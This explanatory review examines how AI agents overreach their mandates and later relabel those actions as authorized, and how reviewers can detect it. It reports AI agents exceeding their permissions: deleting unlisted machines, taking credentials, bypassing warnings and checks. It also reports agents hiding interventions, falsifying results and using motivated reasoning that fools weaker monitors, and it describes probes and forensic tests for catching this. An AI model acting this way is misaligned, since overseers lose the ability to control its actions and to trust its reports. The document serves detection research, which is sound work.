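# Detecting After-the-Fact Rationalization of Unauthorized Actions by AI Agents

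## What does it mean to relabel an action as authorized?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, running commands or sending messages over many steps. Agents sometimes take actions that nobody approved. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went beyond its instructions without checking back. After an unauthorized action, the agent or the person who answers for it can describe the action as part of an approved goal, and a reviewer who sees only that description may accept it. To catch the relabeling, the reviewer has to establish what the agent had permission to do before it acted, which is often harder than establishing what it did. A similar problem arises in science when researchers write hypotheses after seeing their results.

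### Agents, principals and mandates

An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs the model can run, for instance to search a disk or start a server. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the cycle. The model writes a message addressed to the tool, the tool runs, its response is added to the conversation, and the model continues until it ends its turn. Some calls, such as those that send an email or delete a file, are hard or impossible to undo.

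An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The definition refers to persons, and whether software can be part of such a relationship is a separate legal question. AI developers use the same vocabulary anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users among Claude's principals. An overseer is a person who approves, reviews or answers for an agent's actions. One engineer may be both principal and overseer, or an engineer may assign the task while a colleague in security reviews the logs.

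The mandate is what the principal had allowed before the agent acted. It is usually narrower than what the agent is technically able to do. An agent that can delete the files in a workspace does not necessarily have permission to delete them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep to their instructions, and for this reason it leaves the forbidden actions possible in every task.

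An action outside an agent's mandate is an overreach, whatever its motive or result. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotions on its own. The user loses nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision that the user had reserved. In their tests, agents overreached in about a fifth of all runs.

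### Before, during and after the action

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the GPT-5.6 models, describes a real case. A user inside the company allowed a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked for those names in one part of the system and did not find them. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed their active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, which are working copies of code that may hold unsaved changes. It later acknowledged that work on machine 6 may have been lost, and stopped after the user objected.

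OpenAI attributes this kind of misbehavior to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything they do not clearly prohibit. The agent overreached, but by OpenAI's account it acknowledged the possible loss and did not make the action look better than it was.

Suppose the agent had instead reported, "The user wanted unused machines cleared, so I removed 5, 6 and 7." This example is hypothetical and does not come from OpenAI's account. It replaces the user's list of machines with a purpose that might explain the list, and that purpose is broad enough to cover the other three machines. The user may even have wanted fewer idle machines, but permission to remove the listed ones was not permission to pursue that goal by every means.

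We can test such a sentence by considering three moments in order. At t0, the last moment before the action, the principal's permissions cover a set of actions M, the mandate. At t1, the agent takes an action, a. At t2, somebody labels the action as authorized by asserting that a was in M. Relabeling means applying this label falsely, presenting an action outside the mandate as if the mandate had covered it when the agent took it. In the case above, M includes deleting machines 1, 2 and 3 and whatever small steps that requires, but not deleting machine 6.

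Whether the label is true depends only on the situation at t0. It would still be false if machine 6 had turned out to be empty or the user had been glad to lose it. The same cut-off applies in the law of agency. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, "at the time of taking action", that the principal wants it to act that way. A principal can change the mandate during a task, so each action has its own t0. Once the user objected to the deletions, any further deletion would have fallen under a narrower mandate than the first.

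Relabeling is the same whether the agent or a person does it. For example, an engineer relabels the agent's action by telling a manager that the team "had agreed to clear unused machines." The false justification can also come before the action. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes customer-service agents that told the customer something untrue, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old, and then made a change that the rules allowed only if that was true. These agents misstated the fact on which the permission depended, rather than the permission itself. A reviewer can test such a claim in the same way, by checking how old the booking was when the agent acted.

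### Mistakes, lies, later approval and fair readings

Other accounts of an unapproved or unlisted action can look much like relabeling. Small, invented changes to the virtual-machine case show how they differ from it.

Suppose first that the agent deleted machine 5 because an outdated inventory listed that as machine 1's new name. This is an honest mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report on a system in which a second model approves or blocks a coding agent's commands, distinguishes such mistakes from overeager behavior. A mistaken agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test one. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. If the mistaken agent reports that it deleted machine 1, the report misidentifies the machine but does not misrepresent what the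 user authorized, and anyone who checks the machine's identity can correct it.

A mistake about the mandate itself is closer to relabeling. If the agent had misread "1, 2 and 3" as "1 to 7" and still believed this when it reported, its label would be false in the same way as the invented one. But the misreading would have caused the deletion, whereas an agent that relabels invents its reading afterwards to defend what it did. The report at t2 looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer needs something the agent wrote before t1 to tell which happened.

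If the agent instead reported that it had found none of the machines and changed nothing, it would be lying about what it did. The system card describes a real lie of this kind, in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. The script had simply been given the target value. A complete log of tool calls exposes this kind of lie, but it doesn't expose the false label about unused machines. An agent can use that label and still report every deletion correctly, because the label misrepresents what the agent was permitted to do, and a log of actions doesn't record that.

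In another variant, the user hears the whole story and answers that the three machines were useless anyway and can stay deleted. This is ratification, which the American Law Institute defines as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", with the effect that the act counts as if the agent had had authority. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as the principal's assent to be bound by a prior unauthorized act. Ratification only makes sense if the agent lacked authority at t1. An accurate record therefore has two dated entries, one for the unauthorized deletions and one for the later approval. Someone who leaves out the date of the approval and writes that the user had approved the deletions is relabeling them as authorized.

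Fayyazi and colleagues found agents that acted first and then asked for permission as though the action were still pending. When the answer was no, the agents reported that they had been unable to carry it out. The researchers call this "retroactive permission laundering". In a sample they annotated blind, 51 of 61 late requests used wording of this kind. If an agent removed machine 6 and then asked whether it might remove it, the user would answer believing there was still a choice to make. Even a yes would not be open ratification, since the user would not know that the machine had already been removed.

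The last variant is a fair reading of the instruction. Suppose the agent had found machines 1, 2 and 3 and stopped the programs running on them before deleting them. The user never mentioned those programs. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, reprints the legal rule that authority extends to what the principal's words imply and to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them "when the agent determines how to act". A person hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account. A person hired to buy first-edition books may sign a purchase agreement, but may not use it to sign away the principal's right to a trial over an unrelated dispute. Stopping the programs on machine 1 passes this test, but deleting machine 5 fails because it does nothing towards deleting machine 1.

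The legal test is broader than a list of permitted actions. It depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood, so an agent with a good reason to trust the outdated inventory might be legally authorized to delete machine 5 even though the user never wanted it deleted.

A different instruction would change the verdict on the label too. If the user had written "clear the machines nobody is using", and machines 5, 6 and 7 had stood idle for months, then "the user wanted unused machines cleared" would be a plain and accurate report. The words are the same as in the invented relabeling, and only the mandate at t0 has changed. (In the real case the label would have been doubtful on its own terms, since the agent had to kill active processes on the machines.)

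### Why sincerity does not settle the matter

A rationalization is a justification that someone constructs for a choice they have already made, whether or not they believe it. People who construct one often come to believe it. A rationalization can be harmful even when the person believes it, and it is not necessarily a lesser problem than lying.

A false claim of authorization creates the same problem for a reviewer whether or not the agent believes it. Suppose two agents both write the sentence about unused machines. One knows that the user listed three names, while the other settled on the broader reading after the deletion and now believes that is what the user meant. In both cases, the reviewer wrongly concludes that there is no need to restore a backup, warn whoever was working on machine 6, or restrict the agent's access. The sincere agent may even be harder to catch, since it has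 nothing to conceal and will repeat its account under questioning. Anthropic gives an example of what an agent might write to get a command approved: "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". If the user did not approve it, the sentence misleads anyone who relies on it, even if the agent believes it.

Whether an agent believed its own false label matters for what happens next, because an agent that deceives needs a different repair from one that misreads. But this question arises only after somebody has found the label to be false, and it is hard to answer for AI models. Fayyazi and colleagues call the false reports in their experiments knowing because the relevant facts were in the text available to the agent, and because inserting the true activity log before the report lowered the rate of false reports after a late permission request only from 80% to 71%. This establishes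 that the agents had the information, but not that they intended to deceive. A reviewer can reject a false label without determining intent.

### When the mandate is too vague to decide

This assumes that M has a clear boundary. A list of three numbered machines gives it one, but many instructions do not. Conventional software sets permissions in advance as yes or no, whereas agents get much of their authority in ordinary language, which Zhang and colleagues call inherently ambiguous. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. OpenAI expects agents to fill in the details of incomplete instructions while keeping side effects under control, because a user who had to confirm every step would gain little from having an agent. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that when the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described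 a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness".

Suppose the user had written only "clean up the old test machines", and machine 6 has not run for a month but holds a colleague's half-finished experiment. Two sensible people could disagree about whether it is an old test machine, and the user may never have considered the question. If so, no fact at t0 put the deletion inside or outside M, and a reviewer cannot show that a later label is false. Asking the user does not help much, because the user answers at t2, knowing the consequences of the deletion, and may well remember having meant less or more than the words conveyed. Anthropic's incident log has real examples of such ambiguous requests. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies.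 Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name.

Developers can decide in advance whether to treat such cases as authorized. The model that checks commands in Anthropic's system treats everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, whereas OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol assumed the reverse. OpenAI's written rules also require an agent to keep to an agreed scope, even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and to notify the user and ask for approval instead. Such a rule makes the deletion of machine 6 an overreach by default, without establishing what the user meant by "old". A reviewer can check a later label against that default, but the rule also treats some deletions that the user would have welcomed as overreach.

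OpenAI also recommends writing the scope down, with entries for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. Such a record is a commitment if it was made before the action and nobody can alter it unnoticed. A reviewer can then compare it with what the agent did. The comparison is more useful when the record is specific. The phrase "old test machines" is as vague in a locked record as it was in the chat, but a list of three machine names rules out machine 6.

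## Do AI agents exceed their mandates and then justify it?

AI agents do exceed their mandates, and their developers have documented it both in tests and in everyday use. Researchers know far less about how often an agent then claims that its mandate covered the action. This can't be inferred from how often agents overreach, since an agent might overreach often and admit it every time.

### How often agents overreach

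OpenAI estimates how a new model will behave in ordinary work by replaying old tasks. It takes records of coding tasks that its staff gave to earlier agents, cuts each conversation off at some point, and has the new model write the next turn. Another model simulates the tools' responses, so the new model does not act on live systems. A monitor model that looks for misconduct then reads the new model's reasoning and grades the turn from 0 to 4.

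The lower levels include faults such as overstating confidence. Level 3 covers behavior that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking, switching off monitoring or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen the monitor assign level 4 only in false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor.

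When OpenAI replayed tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that deleted the wrong virtual machines, it found more level 3 behavior than with the previous model, GPT-5.5, though the rate was still low. Besides the permissive reading of instructions it diagnosed, OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the cause. In one case from real internal use, a user had asked Sol to keep a data pipeline running, and a job failed because it could not read its files. Sol restarted the job with stored login credentials that the user had not authorized it to look for or move between machines. Since Sol was pursuing the user's goal, it could easily have described this step afterwards as part of the task.

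OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the next model, Astra, with Sol on the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns at level 3 or above and 34 of Astra's. In one of Astra's flagged turns, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it used a service's secret access token to read messages as that service. OpenAI commented that the request covered debugging, but the conversation showed no explicit permission to extract the credential. Although Astra received fewer flags overall, it received more than Sol for searching for credentials.

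These counts can include deceptive reports, such as a fabricated result, as well as unauthorized actions, such as a needless deletion, because the monitor grades both on the same scale. Part of the fall may come from weaker detection. The monitor judges each turn from the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

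OpenAI finds much higher rates in tests designed to provoke overreach. In its test of respect for warnings, an agent doing office work has just met a barrier that it should accept, such as an access error or a content rule. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses with its released products. Another test begins just after a second model has refused one of the agent's commands and told it not to try anything similar. OpenAI also gave the agents extremely difficult hacking exercises with a tempting target planted outside the exercise, and ambiguous instructions for tasks in simulated email, sales and project-management software.

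| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way past a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed a refused command | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a flag at level 3 or above in replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The workplace figures come from runs without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered both rates.

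Sol pushed past 64% of warnings but only 5% of direct refusals, which fits OpenAI's diagnosis. A refusal that forbids similar actions is hard to read as permission, whereas an agent could take an access error to mean that it may still look elsewhere. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made a cleaner comparison, which OpenAI includes in the same document. UK AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Ruling the internet out more explicitly reduced this to 2 of 500 runs.

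Newer models seem to overreach less, though some also recognize tests more often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on the later Claude Fable 5.2, using an environment with a planted shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls this work very tentative. If it holds up, a low rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves when a user gives it real work.

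Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during exercises that should have been offline. It searched about 481 million transcripts for others and found none as serious. The first stage of that search found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, so four in 481 million is not a useful rate. All of these exercises ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models.

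Milder cases occur in evaluations and in Anthropic's use of its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

### What makes overreach more likely

A single overreach is hard to interpret. An agent that deletes a message proposing to restrict it may be protecting itself, or it may have misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Researchers can try to tell which by changing one feature of the situation and rerunning it. If a clarifying instruction stops the deletions, ambiguity was probably the cause.

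UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports a study of 23 models in 11 simulated environments, in which 12 factors could be switched on and off independently. The researchers ran more than 600,000 evaluations with randomly chosen combinations of factors and estimated how much each factor changed the rate of unsanctioned behavior, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions in the situation.

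They classed six of the factors as strategic because these would matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. Examples are a conflict between the agent's goals and its operators' goals, a threat to its continued operation, and whether anyone is monitoring it. The other six were non-strategic, such as the scenario's date or an explicit instruction not to do anything humans would disapprove of.

The two strongest strategic factors were giving the agent an explicit goal, such as "global coordination", and implying that the humans had different aims. Each had a noticeable but modest effect, with an odds ratio of roughly 1.5, meaning that it multiplied the odds of misbehavior, p/(1 − p), by about 1.5. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would do so in about 14% with either factor added, and one that misbehaves in 50% of runs would do so in about 60%.

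The most influential non-strategic factors were the instruction against misaligned behavior and whether the agent had been told to act independently or to consult humans. Strategic factors explained about half of the changes in behavior overall, and between about 30% and 70% for individual models. UK AISI warns that this split is somewhat arbitrary, since a different choice of factors could have shifted it. The researchers found no clear trend with capability, apart from some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict.

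UK AISI concludes that earlier examples of unsanctioned behavior are partly a sign of misalignment rather than confusion. This is consistent with OpenAI's diagnosis of overeager agents, because the two studied different situations. OpenAI was describing coding work, where the agent's goals usually match the user's, whereas UK AISI deliberately introduced conflicts between them. Both found that agents respond to how plainly the limits are stated. But UK AISI acknowledges that it has less evidence about why its factors have these effects. A goal conflict might lead an agent to act against its operators, or it might draw the agent's attention to the opportunity.

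### What agents say afterwards

After exceeding its mandate, an agent may confess, describing the action and admitting that nobody had authorized it. It may stay silent, leaving the action out of an otherwise accurate report. It may misstate what happened. Or it may justify the action, describing it but giving a reason why it was acceptable, for example by relabeling it.

Agents that exceed their mandates often disclose it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested 12 models as research agents in a fictional AI company. The team planned an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the project lead had overruled the agent's objection. In 20 runs for each model, many agents blocked or altered the experiment anyway. Across the 12 models, they told the team about roughly seven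 in eight of these interventions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, intervened in 13 of its 20 runs and disclosed it every time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception. It intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it secretly made the experiment ineffective and then reported that the run had completed successfully. In its reasoning, it considered mentioning the change but decided against it because it read its instructions narrowly, as requiring only a summary of the operations.

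The project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini admitted what it had done and later wrote that these questions had "left me no room to lie by omission". They were hard to evade because they compared the run with something the team had already approved. A general question, such as whether everything had gone well, would have been easier to answer misleadingly.

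This is evidence that such concealment can happen, but it doesn't measure how common it is. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose output mentioned in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be a test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, mentions several destructive actions that other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and early Mythos versions, did not disclose. The same audit found none in the final version of Mythos Preview.

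False reports are common enough for developers to measure them routinely. For example, Sol claimed to have verified an equation and withdrew the claim only when someone challenged it. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Reviewers therefore cannot count on direct questions, although they worked on Gemini in the run described above.

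A confident false report can also mislead someone who has good reason to be suspicious. An automated grader used by peralice marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. At first, peralice took these for grader errors because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did. In this case peralice could check the explanation against the code, but there is not always something to check a claim about permission against.

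### When agents justify themselves

The best evidence on whether agents justify such actions comes from the incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic calls this problem biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that favor justifying its actions.

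Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company in an exercise and found a real one with the same name. It recognized that the company was real, but assumed it must be in scope because the exercise network could reach it. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, which suggests that its belief about permission affected its actions. Its reasoning was careless, but it looks more like a misreading of the mandate than an excuse made up later.

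In a more troubling case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public site while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran this transcript too, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. If it had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its actions more. The stated belief therefore looks at least partly like a rationalization, although it was about whether the action would do harm, not whether anyone had approved it.

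Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions, and it acknowledged possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answers, so questioning it did not settle the matter. In July 2026, Anthropic had explained the incidents by saying that Claude believed its targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic has since said that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's statements about its beliefs.

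Examining a model's internal activity may help, but the results so far are limited. Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5 reports that such analysis indicates the model is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. For the incident itself, the evidence only weakly suggests that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, so a reviewer could have had a complete record of what the models did and still have received a misleading account of why.

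### Why there is no good rate for relabeling

None of these studies measures how often agents falsely claim that they had permission. The false reports that OpenAI lists for its coding test concern completed actions, access to tools, verification and work still in progress, but not authorization. Lynch and colleagues count an intervention as disclosed if the agent tells the team about it, even if the agent insists that it had permission. Some of the disclosures they count could therefore be relabeling.

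Developers have rough estimates, at least for particular tests, of the share of an agent's actions that are overreaches. They have no comparable estimate of the share of those overreaches that the agent later relabels, which could be high even if overreaches are rare. Multiplying the two shares would give the proportion of all actions that are overreaches the agent later relabels.

Fayyazi and colleagues came closest to answering this question when they studied late permission requests. But they counted wording that obscured when the agent had acted, not claims that it already had permission. Their sample also included only agents that asked for permission late, not all agents that overreached.

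UK AISI's tests of Astra show how an agent might come to make the stronger claim. Astra often asked the user for permission before acting, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Sometimes it had recognized in its reasoning that the messages were automated. An agent that did this could later say truthfully that it had asked and received a reply, wrongly suggesting that someone had agreed. OpenAI's account of the tests does not include what Astra reported afterwards.

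An experimenter could measure P(R | O) by giving agents a precise mandate, recording which ones exceed it, and then asking those agents whether the mandate covered their actions. Since Mythos 5 answered differently depending on who it thought would see the answer, the experimenter would also need to vary what the agents are told about who will see their answers.

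## Can a rationalization be recognised from the agent's own explanation?

A reviewer can sometimes recognise a rationalization from the agent's own explanation, but not reliably. If nobody recorded the mandate or a plan beforehand, the reviewer has only the action and the agent's explanation of it. That explanation may be a report written afterwards, or it may be the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Even the chain of thought may be a justification from its first sentence, though the agent writes it before it has done anything that needs defending, because the agent may already be set on an action when it starts to reason about it. This is motivated reasoning, which Anthropic named as one of the problems behind its models' unauthorized access to real systems.

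### How reasoning can win over a monitor

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately induced motivated reasoning in copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained the copies by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests. Four others gave advice, and each was rewarded for recommending one kind of option: the safe one, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff. The researchers then added written principles to each model's instructions that required the opposite of what its training had rewarded. For example, the model trained to recommend immediate payoffs was told to favor delayed ones.

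As training went on, the models followed the principles less, and their reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to fit their answers. One model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society by angering people and so raising awareness of racism. Another had to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit but recommended the immediate payoff, suggesting that the later reward might not be needed in a year. Similarly, an agent that reads "delete machines 1, 2 and 3" as "clear unused machines" still refers to the instruction but changes what it requires.

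Howe and Carroll then tested whether this reasoning could mislead a monitor. They had the original, untrained copy of the same small model judge twice whether each response followed the spirit of the principles, once from the principles and the final answer alone, and once with the reasoning as well. They counted the responses that the monitor correctly marked as violations without the reasoning but approved with it. This number grew over training in all five settings.

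A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did much better. The reasoning misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, however long the training had lasted. But developers usually rely on monitors much smaller than the models they check, because large ones are slow and expensive. A small monitor could pass doubtful cases to a larger one, but it would not pass on cases where it accepted the justification. For the most capable agents, a developer may have no stronger model to use. Howe and Carroll leave open whether a model that capable could catch motivated reasoning in another of similar size.

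They also had Gemini grade how motivated each piece of reasoning was, from 1 to 5, after telling it to look for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. One of the researchers graded 50 of the same responses, matching Gemini's score in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. This suggests that people and capable models can agree on what a rationalization looks like. However, Gemini could compare the model's reading of the written principles with the original text, which a reviewer who has only the action and the explanation can't do.

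The experiment probably exaggerates how easily the problem arises. All the training rewarded behavior that the later instructions prohibited, which a developer is unlikely to do on purpose, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. In the main version, the prompt also asked the advice-giving models for their preferred answer before they worked through the principles, which encourages them to justify that answer. When the researchers told the models to follow the principles rigorously, they complied more often, but in most settings compliance still declined with training.

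The count also leaves out any violation that the monitor caught only because it read the reasoning, and there is evidence that reading it often helps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They found that reading the model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone, even with a weaker model as the monitor. These results are compatible because a plan to cheat in the reasoning helps a monitor, while an explanation of why the rules permit the action can mislead it. The risk of misleading the monitor is one argument for classifiers that never see the agent's reasons.

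### Why an honest record can mislead

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Howe and Carroll point out that faithful reasoning can still be motivated. Suppose an agent wants to finish a cleanup, looks for a reading of its instructions that would allow one more deletion, finds one and accepts it. If its chain of thought accurately records these steps, it is faithful even though the reasoning was biased. A monitor that searches for lies or hidden plans won't find any. Conversely, a model can write a careful and balanced argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

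Text written before an action only partly helps a reviewer distinguish an agent that misread "1, 2 and 3" as "1 to 7" from one that invented a broad reading after its deletions. If the chain of thought from before the deletions already contains the broad reading, the agent did not invent it afterwards. But it may have invented it beforehand to permit deletions it was going to make anyway. To rule that out, the reviewer would have to know whether the agent would have read the instruction the same way with nothing to gain.

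### Signs in the model's internal activity

If a model is set on an answer before it starts writing, its internal activity might show evidence of this. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for this evidence in three small open models: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to one of the choices. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer the model had apparently already given, or a hidden label marking one choice as correct.

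Let a be the model's answer without the hint, h the hinted choice, and b the model's answer with the hint. Nearly all responses fell into one of these groups:

| Response | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | a ≠ h | b = h |
| Aligned | a = h | b = h |
| Resistant | a ≠ h | b = a |

Someone who sees only the hinted version can recognize a resistant response because the model did not choose the hinted answer. Motivated and aligned responses are harder to tell apart, since both end with the hinted answer and the reasoning may present it as the model's own conclusion. For the expert and hidden-label hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint, so that the detector could not rely on an open admission.

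Their detector was a probe, a separate program much smaller than the language model. It learns from labeled examples to predict whether a response is motivated, using the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The probe measures the distance between the activations in a new case, x, and those in a labeled example, x′, as √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)). The closer they are, the more the example's label counts toward the prediction. The matrix M sets how much each direction of difference matters, and training repeatedly adjusts it to give more weight to the directions that best predict the label.

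Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted motivated responses with an AUC of 65% to 82%, depending on the model, the questions and the hint. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano on all three models, though only narrowly on Llama.

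These figures are well above chance but too low to establish that a particular explanation is motivated. A detector with an AUC of 80% might, for example, catch 70% of motivated explanations and wrongly flag 25% of the others. If 10 explanations in 1,000 were motivated, it would catch 7 of them and raise about 250 false alarms. A developer could use the detector to choose which cases to investigate further.

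Another set of probes recovered the hinted choice from activations at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. In one example with Qwen and an expert hint, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even though its text never mentions the hint. Still, the hint was almost as easy to recover when the model had rejected it, so its presence in the activations doesn't prove that it caused the answer.

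Applying this to an agent's overreach would be difficult. The reviewer needs access to the model's activations, which usually only its developer has unless the model is open. Mirtaheri and Belkin ask whether their results hold beyond multiple-choice questions with planted hints. They could identify the motivated responses only because they had also asked each question without the hint. To train a similar probe for excuses about permission, a developer would need to know how the agent reads its instructions when it has no reason to stretch them.

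### Testing the explanation by experiment

Investigators can sometimes tell whether an explanation is a rationalization by running the agent again under different conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who study such methods, uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took a harmful or suspicious action. The post distinguishes mistakes, in which the model caused harm without realizing it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violated the user's intent. An agent that has reasoned its way to a convenient reading of its instructions falls between the two.

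The post describes an investigation of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking. The user asked it to add an automatic check for type errors to a code library and then commit the change (save it to the project's history). The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could fix them all or bypass the check, but the instructions prohibited bypassing it. The model did so anyway in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, as well as justifications such as "My approach is more proper than the user's".

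The researchers first tested whether the model had simply misunderstood the task. If it had, it should sometimes have made the same mistake when they described the case in the third person and asked what should be done, but it never recommended leaving the errors unfixed. They also varied the number of errors. The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as they would expect if it was avoiding work.

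They then checked for concealment by letting the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. A narrow review would miss the workaround, while a broad one would reveal it. The model never chose the narrow review more often after cheating, although a model that knew the user would object might be expected to. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warn that the model may have misunderstood the choice, suspected a test, or been unwilling to cover up its work.

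The concealment check is better at detecting agents that lie than agents that believe their own rationalizations, because sincere agents may willingly choose the broad review. Comparing judgments in the first and third person is more useful for detecting sincere rationalization because it tests the excuse itself.

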